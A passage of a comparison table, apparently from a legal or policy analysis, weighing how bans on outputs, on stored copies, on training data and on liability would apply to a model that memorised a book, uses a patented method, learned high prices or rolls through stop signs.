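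| Memorized book | A ban on stored copies works if courts treat the weights as a copy | A ban on reciting the book is easy to test, but a filter can satisfy it while the text stays in the weights | Leaving the book out of training prevents most copying, though quotations elsewhere may remain | Gives a clear claim over recited passages, and a weaker one if nobody has extracted any |
| Patented method | Fits the purpose of patent law, but the steps are hard to prove | Would also ban lawful alternatives that get the same result | Saved weights and training records help to prove the steps | Reaches a host that runs the method unknowingly, but often not one with servers abroad |
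| Learned high price | A ban on sharing confidential data misses sellers that watch public prices | Could catch it, but may punish sellers that are merely bad at pricing | Simulations can reveal it if they include the right competitors | Achieves little while the law requires an agreement |
| Rolling stop | Removes a written function completely; a trained network has no such function to remove | Covers both versions, and a road test is cheap | New examples of full stops help but guarantee nothing | Discourages crashes more than harmless rolling |
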